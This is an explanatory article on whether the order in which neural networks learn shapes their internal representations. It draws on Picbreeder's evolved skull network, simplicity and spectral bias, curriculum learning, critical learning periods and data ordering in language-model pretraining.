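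Changing the sign of w only reflects the picture, so the loss is the same for w and −w, and its gradient is zero at w = 0. That doesn't guarantee that the point is stable. It could be a local minimum, where small disturbances die out, or a local maximum, where they grow.

Picbreeder used random mutations, and nothing in them cancels to preserve the symmetry, so a mutation could break it at any time. The symmetry survived because people kept choosing descendants that had it. The derivation is therefore relevant to whether gradient descent could have kept a symmetry it was given early, which researchers would need to know for an experiment on learning order.

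### Why might the early picture be well represented?

The argument from order has a gap. The network trained on the skull had a symmetric output but asymmetric hidden layers. If gradient descent had learned the symmetric dish first, it might have produced the same mismatch, and the skull would have inherited a fractured representation of the dish.

Picbreeder's early networks may have been too small to represent the left and right halves of a picture separately. According to Woolley and Stanley, the first ones had a single hidden unit and five connections, whereas one Gaussian unit is enough to make a picture symmetric. If so, the benefit comes from learning symmetry while the network is small, and a large network with a fixed architecture might gain nothing from the same sequence of pictures.

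So the growth of the networks is an obvious alternative to order as an explanation. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that starting small probably helped users find basic organising principles early. In the interview, Stanley says that evolution, growing networks and the lack of a final goal might each be essential, and that nobody knows enough yet to choose between them. He also says that the team noticed the difference between the networks first and looked for an explanation afterwards. The skull can therefore suggest the order hypothesis, but testing it requires new cases.

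The trained skull network had the same mixture of activation functions as the evolved one, so the mixture cannot explain the difference by itself. The effect may still depend on the mixture, because it lets a single mutation add a ready-made symmetric unit.

The effect of human choice is harder to separate from the effect of order. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people tend to select basic regularities early, partly because they find symmetry beautiful. But people also made the selections in every later generation, and they kept favouring networks whose mutations made coordinated changes. The skull network's good structure might come as much from selection in its last 40 generations as from the early discovery of symmetry.

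To separate the effect of selection from that of growth, Huizinga and colleagues compared 9,585 Picbreeder networks with randomly grown ones. For each network, they took its published parent, or a minimal starting network if it had none, and added units and connections at random until the result was the same size, repeating this ten times. The real networks were more modular than the random ones, meaning that their connections fell more neatly into groups, and only selection could explain the difference. But the median difference was 0.0039 on a measure whose maximum is 1. The team also found networks with low modularity scores that still allowed separate control over parts of their pictures, so modular wiring is an imperfect guide to representation.

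They also describe a counterexample, a picture called "Dolphin". Most connections in its network affect the eye, snout, head and water at once. It came from the same website, under the same conditions of growing networks, human choice and no set target, so those conditions evidently don't guarantee a good representation. It is unknown whether the dolphin's ancestors learned its regularities in a worse order, and finding out would help test the hypothesis.

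### Giving evolution a target

Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of network and NEAT algorithm as Picbreeder but replaced the users with a fixed goal. They chose six Picbreeder images as targets and rewarded each new network for how closely its picture matched its target. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with up to 30,000 generations per run.

| Target | Successful runs | Original network | Average successful network |
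|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 6 units, 5 connections | 19.5 units, 23.4 connections |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 7 units, 7 connections | 20.3 units, 26.4 connections |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 10 units, 16 connections | 18 units, 24 connections |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | 9 units, 12 connections | none |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | 25 units, 75 connections | none |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | 23 units, 57 connections | none |

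Woolley and Stanley attribute the larger networks to searching for a fixed target. Such a search keeps any small change that brings part of the picture closer to the target, and each change adds a little structure, so the result is a patchwork. A user evolved the original eye in 12 generations, and for roughly the first seven the pictures looked nothing like an eye. A search that selected for resemblance to an eye would have discarded those ancestors.

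Kumar and colleagues cite this experiment as a hint that the lack of a fixed goal mattered more than NEAT did. The experiment shows that NEAT alone is not enough to rediscover the skull, but it is weaker evidence about representation, because the bloated networks appeared only for the three simplest images. One of those, "Simple", came straight from Picbreeder's starting population, so its network was already about as small as a Picbreeder network could be.

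The networks also look oddly similar in size across targets, with roughly 20 units and 25 connections whether the target needed 5 connections or 57. The final networks that Woolley and Stanley print for the failed skull runs have between 22 and 29 connections, compared with 57 in the original skull. The search's settings may have influenced network size as much as the goal did. The search also used a population of 150, compared with 15 in Picbreeder, and divided it into species, which Picbreeder did not do.

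The experiment suggests that order and the absence of a goal overlap as explanations. Having no fixed goal may help because it lets a network pass through a crescent and a dish on the way to a skull. If so, a trainer who already knew the sequence could get the same benefit by setting each picture as a goal in turn. The sequence alone would not be enough if the benefit came from something else about open-ended search (search that keeps collecting interesting discoveries without a fixed final goal), such as the constant selection for useful mutations.

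### Replacing the people

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* rebuilds Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the pictures, without a set target. It repeats the weight sweeps on a skull that emerged there, adding between −1 and 1 to each weight, and shows the sweeps that changed the picture most.

The changes were fairly smooth, and most of the altered pictures still resembled skulls, which is much better than the result for the trained skull in the original comparison. However, the team found no weight that cleanly opened the mouth or closed an eye, as weights did in the skull that people bred.

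One skull isn't enough to show that open-ended search provides part of the benefit and human taste the rest. This skull is also cruder than the original, so its network may simply have had fewer separate features to control. The team notes that the comparison with the trained skull changes the learning algorithm too, from gradient descent to NEAT. The models had something of a goal, since their instructions asked for images that resembled familiar objects. The sweeps examine only the finished network, so they don't show whether its symmetry arrived early.

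There is also some evidence that representations can improve without a change in the order of learning. Sheppard and colleagues obtained more regular hidden patterns by adding a term to the loss, without changing the order of the targets. Order could still be one of several causes.

### An experiment that would isolate order

No published experiment seems to have trained a network by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors in sequence, although the materials to do so exist. The team that rebuilt Picbreeder used a dataset with the ancestry of 9,758 published images, and the networks are small enough to train many times.

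A controlled test would use the layered skull architecture and give every network the same random starting weights and the same total number of training steps. Only the targets before the final skull would differ:

- the skull's ancestors in their historical order;
- the same ancestors in a shuffled order;
- unrelated pictures of similar complexity;
- the skull itself from the beginning.

In the last stage, every network would have to train on the skull until all of them drew it equally well. If the historical order produced better representations than the shuffled one, order would be responsible. If both orders produced equally good representations, and better ones than the unrelated pictures did, the content of the ancestors would matter but not their sequence. If all three produced better representations than training on the skull alone, that would suggest that practice on any variety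 of pictures helps.

The researchers could measure symmetry instead of judging it by eye. They could split each hidden map into a mirror-symmetric part and a remainder, then calculate the symmetric part's share of the layer's total squared activity. Rotating the layer's basis doesn't change this share, so the measure avoids much of the earlier worry about looking at the wrong combinations of units. The apple would need a different measure, such as how much changing its stem also changes its body. The researchers could also run the retraining test suggested earlier on each finished network, using a new expression.

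Two more experiments would address the gaps in the argument. To separate keeping a symmetry from acquiring it, one could take the evolved network from generation 36, add spare units with random weights, and train it on the skull by gradient descent. The derivation above covers only networks in which every unit is symmetric, so it does not predict whether training would build on the old units or use the new, asymmetric ones. To separate the effect of learning order from the effect of adding units, one could repeat the main comparison with networks that start small and gain units as they train.

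The test should cover many lineages, including unsuccessful ones like the dolphin's. We know the skull's ancestry was a good route only because it ended in a good network, and choosing other lineages for their good outcomes would bias the test in favour of the hypothesis.

Learning a symmetry early might also have no effect, or do harm. *side quests in curriculum learning and regularization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to structure the inside of a small network by teaching it key concepts first and adding complexity gradually. The post concludes that ordered data are "mostly harmful". That network did not draw pictures, and a poor choice of concepts or timing could have caused the failure. Still, the result is a reason to compare the shuffled and historical orders before assuming that the historical one will work better.

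## In what order do networks learn when nobody sets the order?

Gradient descent learns some things before others even when the training examples come in random order. It generally goes from simple to complex, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. This makes the trained skull network harder to explain, because mirror symmetry looks like one of the simplest facts about a skull, and one might expect gradient descent to learn it early without help from Picbreeder's users. The explanation depends on what "simple" means. Most of the research measures the simplicity of the function a network computes, and the two skull networks compute the same function, so this measure can't distinguish them.

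### Strong patterns before weak ones

The order is easiest to calculate for a network with two layers of weights and no σ, whose output is W₂W₁x. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives how such a network learns from small starting weights.

Suppose a network has to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals move, eat, have eyes and have blood, and both plants have roots, leaves, sap and seeds. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. These facts fit in a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each property and a column for each item. The table is the correlation between the network's inputs and its desired outputs.

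Singular value decomposition splits the table into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items to a pattern across the properties and has a strength, s. Here the mode for animals in general has strength 3, as does the one for plants. The mode that separates the canary from the salmon has strength 1, as does the one that separates the oak from the rose.

Under the assumptions of the analysis, each mode grows independently of the others. Let a be the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far. This is the product of a weight into the hidden layer and a weight out of it, and each of the two grows in proportion to the other. If they are equal, then

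τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow while a is tiny, fast in the middle and slow again as a approaches s, so the learning curve is S-shaped. The time a mode takes to grow from a₀ to a is

t = (τ/2s) · ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

Starting from a₀ = 0.001, the animal mode reaches 90% of its full strength at about 1.70τ, and the canary-salmon mode does so at about 4.55τ. At 1.70τ, the canary-salmon mode has reached only 3%. So for a while the network can tell animals from plants but can barely tell a canary from a salmon.

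During that time the network also partly attributes flying to the salmon, although no training example supports this. The animal mode assigns flying equally to both animals, and only the canary-salmon mode removes it from the salmon. The network's output for "the salmon flies" climbs to just under one half at around 2τ, then falls back to zero. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, compare such errors with children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. They also show that when data come from a branching family tree, broad distinctions have larger strengths than fine ones, so the network learns the broad ones first, as children generally do.

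Nobody arranged the examples to produce this order. The 2018 analysis assumes the network sees them all in random order on each pass, with a learning rate so small that many examples go by before the weights change much. Reshuffling them therefore makes little difference, but changing their content does. If the two animals shared one property instead of four, the animal mode would have a strength of about 1.73 and would take 2.79τ. The order also depends on depth, because a network with a single layer of weights would take about 2.30τ to learn 90% of any of these modes, strong or weak.

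Small starting weights also limit the matrix Q from Braun and colleagues' analysis, which could otherwise stretch or shear the hidden layer's activity. Saxe and colleagues find that Q is then close to a pure rotation, which preserves the similarities between items. In this model, at least, ordinary training therefore produces a hidden layer that reflects the structure of the task, with animals near animals and plants near plants.

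Real networks have a nonlinear function σ, and their inputs are usually correlated. In 2013 Saxe and colleagues also trained a network whose σ was tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, on data from a five-level tree. It learned in much the same way, but they warned that the similarity was likely to be "problem dependent".

### Adding one unit at a time

More recent theory explains similar stages in a wider range of networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) attributes these stages to saddles, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions, like a mountain pass. Near a saddle the weights barely change, so the loss stays on a plateau. The loss then drops quickly as the network moves away, until the network approaches another saddle.

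At each of these saddles, the network computes a function that a smaller network could compute. A function is "simple" here if it needs few effective units. In a ReLU network, a simple function has few bends, and in a transformer, it uses few attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a text.

A large network can behave like a small one because two units with exactly the same weights receive the same gradients, so they stay identical and act as a single unit. As with the symmetric picture network, gradient descent preserves a simplification the network already has.

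Zhang and colleagues find two reasons why networks recruit units gradually. In linear networks, this results from the data, because the strongest mode grows first in all the units at once. When units depend on the square of their weights, the unit that happens to start largest grows faster than the others. They illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v². If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second has reached only about 0.08 by the time the first reaches 1.

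A test of this distinction made all the modes equally strong. In linear networks, this removed every plateau except the one at the start. In a simplified attention model that depends on squared weights, the plateaus became shorter but did not disappear. So the order of learning can depend on the random starting weights as well as the data.

The theory has limits that matter for the skull. It analyzes the dynamics only of networks with two layers of weights, and training must start near a state with few effective units. Large random starting weights almost never satisfy that condition. Even with small starting weights, tanh networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general.

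*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses how deeper ReLU networks escape the first saddle, and proves that a single mode dominates the best escape direction in the deeper layers. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the training dynamics after this escape as an open problem for deep networks.

### Coarse shapes before fine detail

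Networks also tend to fit slow variation in the target function before rapid variation, which is known as spectral bias. Frequency here means how often the function rises and falls as the input changes, not how often something appears in the data. In a picture, low frequencies make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up sharp edges and texture.

*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) tested the order in which networks learn frequencies by training them on sums of ten sine waves. In one version the amplitudes rose with frequency from 0.1 to 1, so the slowest wave was also the weakest. The networks still fitted the slowest waves first. In the linear model, by contrast, the strength of a pattern determines when the network learns it.

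For very wide networks with one hidden layer, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) finds that learning time grows with the square of the frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long to learn. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that such networks learn along separate directions, each at its own rate. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, smoother patterns are easier to learn.

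Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found the effect in modern image classifiers, not just toy problems. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that it appears with quasi-Newton methods as well as gradient descent. Quasi-Newton methods use information about the curvature of the loss to choose their steps. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes a tendency towards simple functions even before training, so some of the preference for simplicity doesn't come from the order of learning.

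### Simple statistics before complex ones

Researchers can also study the order by examining what a network has learned about its data at each stage. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) did this in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks.

They used three imitations of the collection. The crudest kept only each class's average image and its covariances, which measure how pairs of pixel values vary together. Its images look nothing like the objects. The other two came from image generators and were more realistic. The team trained separate copies of the same classifier, all with the same starting weights, on the real photographs and on each imitation, then tested every copy on real photographs.

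For about the first 50 steps, the classifier trained on the crudest imitation did as well as the one trained on real photographs. Classifiers trained on the two better imitations did as well for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. This suggests that nearly everything useful the classifier learns at first comes from averages and covariances, and that it uses more complex statistics later.

The same pattern appeared in several other architectures and in a classifier already trained on a different image collection. That classifier's starting weights were large and strongly correlated, so the pattern doesn't require small, random starting weights.

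Refinetti and colleagues also analysed a single unit that separates two classes. It used the class averages first, then the covariances and then more complex statistics, but its boundary between the classes stayed a straight line. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that deep networks start with an essentially linear classifier, but left open which measure of complexity rises during training.

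In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. For example, they adjusted pictures from one class until their averages and covariances matched those of a second class. A network that relied only on those statistics would assign the pictures to the second class. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network did so more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The effect faded as training continued.

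A similar order appeared in Pythia, a family of language models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. The test texts were random sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some reproduced only how often each token occurs, and others also reproduced how often each token follows another. The models' loss on the first kind reached its early low point before their loss on the second. Retraining from different random starting weights barely changed the loss curves, so the order is at least fairly reproducible.

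The fading matters to the argument from order, which depends on later learning building on early learning. Belrose and colleagues speculate that more sophisticated features eventually eclipse the early ones, in a form of catastrophic forgetting. If so, later learning won't necessarily build on what the network learned first. However, a good classifier *should* stop misclassifying altered pictures, and the early features might still be there, outweighed by later ones.

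Learning simple features first can also do harm. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments by Shah and colleagues in which networks could separate two classes by either a simple feature or a more complex one. The networks tended to use the simple feature even when it separated the classes by a smaller margin.

### Lazy and rich learning

A network's outputs can improve in an orderly sequence while its hidden layers change very little. In what is called lazy learning, a wide network that starts with large enough weights fits its data while each weight moves only slightly. The hidden units keep nearly the same random features they started with, and training mostly changes how the network combines them. In rich learning, also called feature learning, the hidden units change substantially.

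Cao and colleagues' proof relies on an approximation that holds in the lazy case. A lazy network can therefore learn low frequencies before high ones while its hidden layer stays about as disorganised as it was at the start. The linear networks that Saxe's team studied are at the rich end, because they start with almost nothing in the hidden layer and add modes one after another.

The transition between the two is gradual. As Zhang and colleagues increased the size of the random starting weights, the plateaus became shorter and the stages less distinct, but networks with intermediate starting weights still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity.

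The structure of the starting weights matters as well as their size. The team found that linear networks with large starting weights still learned in stages when those weights already formed a simple pattern, equivalent to only a few effective units. The researchers conjecture that feature learning depends on how close the starting weights are to such a pattern. This is encouraging for the idea that early structure helps, because a network that has already learned something simple might be a good starting point even if its weights are large. But the team tested this only in linear networks and set up the simple pattern by hand.

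### Why did the skull's symmetry not come first?

A pattern's frequency doesn't determine whether it is symmetric. For example, cos(kx) and sin(kx) have the same frequency, but only cos(kx) is mirror-symmetric around x = 0. A network that learns low frequencies first may draw a blurred skull before a sharp one, and the blurred skull can be symmetric even if no hidden unit is symmetric.

The same problem affects any measure that depends only on the function a network computes. A preference for simple functions cannot favour one skull network over the other, because both produce the same picture. It also doesn't rule out complexity that cancels out before the output, like the ripples in the trained network.

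A small example shows why gradient descent can leave such patterns in place. Suppose the correct output doesn't depend on x, but two linear hidden units both respond to x, with incoming weights of 1 and −0.5. Both have outgoing weights of 1, so the output changes by 0.5 when x increases by 1, and training needs to reduce this change to zero. Gradient descent in small steps stops as soon as the two units' effects cancel, when the incoming weights are about 0.85 and −0.67. Both units still respond to x, and the second responds more strongly than it did at the start, even though the output would also be correct if neither responded.

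If all four starting weights are a hundred times smaller, so are the final ones. Any useful features the network learns would then be much larger than these leftovers. Small starting weights could therefore help a network end up with a more symmetric hidden layer, but the example doesn't show this for deep nonlinear networks.

Kumar and colleagues used the standard LeCun normal initialisation, which makes the random starting weights large enough for signals to stay roughly the same size as they pass through the layers. Their loss curves fell smoothly, with no obvious stages. We would expect this from a network that starts far from any simple arrangement, but it is only weak evidence, because many small stages could also add up to a smooth curve.

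Using every pixel at every step may also have helped preserve traces of the random starting weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) suggests that the randomness of ordinary SGD can erase some of these traces, while smoother training may keep them.

The theory based on effective units comes closest to explaining what a better outcome would require. Symmetry is simple by this theory's measure because it takes only one Gaussian unit, so a network that began using its units one at a time might find it early. But the theory gives no reason to expect this of the trained skull network, which was deep, mixed several activation functions and had a standard random start. A useful experiment would be to train the same network from a range of smaller starting weights and measure the symmetry of its hidden layers. Very small weights might make training extremely slow, since the signal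 would shrink at every layer.

Symmetry is also simple as a reusable rule. "The left side mirrors the right" is a short statement that applies to the eyes, the teeth and anything else the network might draw later. Gradient descent might favour such short descriptions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a more complex rule is worth adopting only if it shortens the description of the data enough to justify the added complexity. On the paper's partly synthetic benchmark, networks came to rely on features in the same order as an ideal compressor. But this result concerns which features of the input a network relies on, and doesn't imply that the network will store a rule once and reuse it.

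A short rule can still be hard for gradient descent to find. The standard example is parity, the task of saying whether an odd number of certain inputs are on. XOR is parity with two inputs. If the relevant inputs are hidden among many others, learning time rises steeply with the number of relevant inputs. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites earlier work showing that networks make gradual progress on parity that doesn't show in the loss until performance suddenly improves.

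A network learns a target more easily when learning part of it already reduces the error. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023) measures this with a quantity called the leap, roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network must discover at once. With inputs coded as +1 and −1, the product x₁x₂x₃ is the parity of three inputs and has a leap of 3. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains the same product but has a leap of only 1, because each term adds one new input.

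The paper conjectures that learning time grows roughly as d² for the second target and d³ for the first, where d is the total number of inputs. With 100 inputs, that gives 10,000 for the second and 1,000,000 for the first, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The paper proves a version of this for certain functions and networks with one hidden layer. The longer formula is easier to learn because learning its first terms helps the network learn the last. The skull's ancestors may have helped in a similar way with symmetry, but a network trained only on the finished skull was never trained on them.

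## Does changing the order of the training data change how well a network performs?

Changing the order of the training data usually has only a small effect on a network's performance. Image classifiers that train for long enough on correctly labelled pictures reach almost the same accuracy whether they see easy pictures first, hard pictures first or a random mixture. But an easy-first order helps when training is short, and a poor start can do harm that later training doesn't repair. Language models can also gain a percent or more if the size of the training steps suits the order of the data.

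### From "starting small" to curriculum learning

A curriculum is a deliberate ordering of training data or tasks, usually from easy to hard. Jeffrey Elman made an influential case for using one in his 1993 paper on "the importance of starting small". He trained small networks to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. The networks failed when training included complex sentences from the start, but succeeded when simple sentences came first. They also succeeded on the full mixture when he limited their memory at first and gradually extended it.

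Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reached the opposite conclusion in 1999. In their simulations with similar artificial languages, networks learned the full language without any simplification. Starting with simple sentences made the results worse, especially when the language had realistic restrictions on which words go together.

Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues revived the idea of training on easy examples first in 2009, under the name "curriculum learning". In one of their experiments, a classifier did better on varied shapes, such as rectangles and ellipses, if it had first trained on regular ones, such as squares and circles. Later results were mixed. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) notes that in machine translation, training from hard to easy sometimes worked best.

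### Twenty-five thousand image classifiers

*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) reports the most thorough test on images, with more than 25,000 models trained on four collections of photographs. The researchers rated an image as easier the more reliably models trained without it classified it correctly. Each curriculum began with a fraction of the images and added the rest over time, ordered from easiest to hardest, from hardest to easiest, or at random. The random order was a control that separated the effect of order from the effect of a growing training set.

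For CIFAR-10 and the similar but harder CIFAR-100, the team tried 180 growth schedules with each of the three orders, training each combination from three random starts. They also ran ordinary training 540 times, because the best of 180 schedules will look good by luck alone. If chance moves the average of three runs by about 0.2 percentage points, for example, the best of 180 such averages will typically be about half a point above the mean. Many curricula beat the mean of the ordinary runs, but none was significantly better than the best results from an equally large set of ordinary runs. The three orders did about equally well.

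The full-length runs took 35,200 training steps. Easy-first order gave no benefit at that length or at 17,600 steps, but it helped at 1,760 steps and helped more at 352. Hard-first order did not help at either of those two shorter lengths. At 352 steps, starting with a small set of images and adding more in random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain from easy-first order at that length came from starting with fewer images.

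Easy-first order also performed best by a large margin when Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels. But the best schedules at 20% and 60% noise never used the mislabelled images, so their advantage came from leaving out bad data and is little evidence that the order of the good data matters.

The team also checked whether the order in which a network is shown images changes the order in which it learns them. Hard-first training made networks learn difficult images sooner. Easy-first training barely changed the order of learning, presumably because gradient descent already tends to learn easy images first. This may be why an easy-first curriculum achieves so little. It also matters for the argument of Kumar's team, which depends on when a network learns something, because a curriculum can rearrange the data without changing that timing very much.

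### When a bad start does lasting harm

Poor data early in training can permanently reduce a network's accuracy. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated a childhood cataract by blurring the CIFAR-10 images at the start of training, shrinking each from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. After some number of epochs (passes through the training set), they restored the sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs, the full length of the control network's training. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy was much lower than the control network's, with up to three times as many errors.

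Timing mattered as well as duration. When the blur lasted for a fixed 40 epochs, it did the most damage if it began around epoch 30, and little or none if it began late. By contrast, networks recovered completely from a period of upside-down images or scrambled labels. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them. The researchers say this is because blurred images falsely teach the network that pictures have no fine structure.

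Training on blurred images before sharp ones is also a kind of curriculum, since the network sees coarse patterns before fine detail. Networks tend to learn in roughly that order anyway, but keeping the images blurred for too long harmed performance. Starting with simple data is therefore not a safe rule by itself.

Achille and colleagues link the effect to Fisher information, which measures how much a network's outputs would change if its weights changed slightly. Fisher information rises quickly early in training and then falls, even while accuracy is still improving, and the network's sensitivity to blur follows the same curve. When a network trains on blurred images, its top layer becomes dominant. If training switches to sharp images early enough, the middle layers regain importance, but after a later switch the balance doesn't change. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show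 that the change in Fisher information causes the critical period.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found a simpler mechanism in networks without the nonlinearity σ. They studied a network with two separate pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs add together. If they blocked one pathway early in training, the other learned the features instead and kept them. Blocking it late had almost no effect.

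A small calculation shows why. Suppose two pathways together have to learn one pattern of strength 3, and let a and b be the amounts the first and second have learned. Learning stops when a + b = 3. An early block on the second pathway leaves a at 0.1 and b at 0.001. If each pathway has a single layer of weights, both then grow at the same speed, so the gap stays at about 0.1 and they finish at about 1.55 and 1.45. If each has two layers, its growth is proportional to what it has already learned, so the 100-to-1 ratio persists and they finish at about 2.97 and 0.03. If the block begins after a + b has reached 3, it changes nothing because no error is left to learn from. The effect therefore depends on the depth of the pathways and on the block starting early, as the team found.

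In this example, however, the total output is correct either way. Early learning can do lasting damage to performance only if what the network learned fits the later training data well enough to remain in place but generalises badly. Kleinman and colleagues produced such damage in a second linear model, which trained on one table and then had to fill in the missing entries of another. The same three researchers had earlier found a partial remedy for networks that combine several sensory sources. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), networks that also had to reconstruct one source from another were much more resilient.

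Training first on part of the data can lower a network's final accuracy, even when nothing is wrong with that part. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) split a set of images at random into two halves. They trained one network on the first half until it stopped improving and then on the full set, which they call a warm start. They trained another on the full set from fresh random weights. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the warm-started network did worse on new images. For an 18-layer classifier trained with Adam, the warm start lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 74.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.4% to 35.0% on CIFAR-100. On photographs of house numbers, an easier task, accuracy barely changed, from 93.6% to 93.5%.

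Even a few epochs of training on the first half of the data hurt performance. Some settings closed the gap, but training with them took about as long as starting afresh, and the networks that generalised well ended up with weights that no longer resembled those from the first round of training.

Ash and Adams noticed that images from the second half produced much larger gradients than familiar ones, so the network was no longer learning from its data evenly. Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, changes every weight θ between the two rounds:

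θ → λθ + a little random noise, with λ between 0 and 1

Shrinking the weights keeps most of the network's existing answers but makes it less confident in them, which evens out the gradients. Shrinking them closed most of the gap while keeping much of the time saved.

*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) later reproduced both effects in an 18-layer classifier. Training first on only 1,000 images lowered the final accuracy even after 160 epochs on the full set, and training on them for longer lowered it further. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) treats warm-starting as part of a wider problem called loss of plasticity, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning from new data. One suspected cause is that weights grow during training, so each step changes them proportionally less.

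What a network learns early can persist, but these results suggest it may be a poor foundation for later learning.

### Ordering text from easy to hard

Order could matter more for language models than for the image classifiers. Language models usually see most of their data only once, and much of it is of poor quality, which resembles the short training and noisy data with which Wu's team found a benefit. However, an early study, *Curriculum learning for language modeling* (Campos, 2021), tried a range of linguistic curricula and found no compelling evidence that they helped.

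Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Beyond Random Sampling*. They trained over 200 models with between 0.5 billion and 3 billion weights and compared their average accuracy on eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They measured a text's difficulty in six ways, including its readability, its variety of vocabulary, and how far it can be compressed.

In the strictest comparison, models with 0.5 billion weights were trained on the same 10 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from easy to hard. Most of the sorted runs were ahead for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, after which the gap narrowed. Sorting by vocabulary variety gave a best score 1.8% above the shuffled run's, with 17.9% fewer steps. The largest gain came from training in this order first, then on another 10 billion shuffled tokens. That model finished up to 3.5% ahead of one trained on shuffled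 text throughout, and the gain was still about 3.1% when training was extended to 100 billion tokens.

Sorted data might help only because the model has seen less bad text by the time it reaches its best score. The researchers tested this by shuffling the text each model had seen up to that point and training a new model on it. The new models beat the random baseline but did worse than the models trained on sorted data. So seeing less bad text explains part of the gain, and order explains some of the rest.

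The size of the gain is less certain. The study compared about 30 combinations of difficulty measure and schedule, and often reported the best score during a run instead of the final one, which makes it more likely that chance inflated the gains. But the team repeated six of the strongest settings twice, and the gains held on average.

Two later studies reached more cautious conclusions. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia language models on text in random order and under three linguistic curricula. The models went through the same sequence of learning phases in every case. The curricula made training more stable in smaller models, but the difference shrank as model size increased. Sorting by linguistic difficulty also changed when the models saw each source, such as code or web pages, so the study cannot separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source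 order.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model built for mathematics and web search, describes a curriculum on a much larger scale. During a training stage of 0.99 trillion tokens, its developers sorted general text by vocabulary complexity and mixed in code and mathematics separately. In a controlled comparison, the curriculum improved the model's predictions of code and mathematics but worsened its predictions of general text by 0.03 to 0.09 bits per byte.

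### Saving the best data for last

Developers now commonly train a language model on a huge amount of web text and then, in a stage called mid-training, on a smaller amount of carefully chosen material, such as mathematics and code. Whether this stage works best at the very end of training depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

Most training runs reduce the learning rate towards the end, because small steps average out the noise from random samples. This works well on shuffled data. In *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), a model with 610 million weights reached a lower loss after training on 80 tokens per weight with the rate falling steadily to zero than after training on 200 tokens per weight with the rate falling only to a tenth of its peak.

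If the best data comes last, though, the schedule can reduce how much the model learns from it, because the steps are tiny by then. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly over the whole run, the last 10% of the data gets only about 0.16% of the total step size if the rate ends at zero. With a constant rate it gets 10%. The practical difference is smaller than this, since later training can overwrite what a model learned from earlier data.

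Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of filtered web text, either shuffled or sorted from low to high quality by an automatic score. With a constant learning rate, sorting gave a clearly lower loss on held-out high-quality text. This advantage shrank as the learning rate decay became longer or steeper, and eventually became negligible.

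A constant learning rate alone leaves a model noisy, so the team also tried averaging the weights from the last six saved versions of the model. This reduces noise without shrinking the steps. The table shows average percent accuracy on eight benchmarks. The "late decay" schedule keeps the learning rate constant for most of training and lowers it at the end.

| Learning rate | Shuffled data | Low to high quality |
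|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Late decay | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaged weights | 49.94 | 50.95 |

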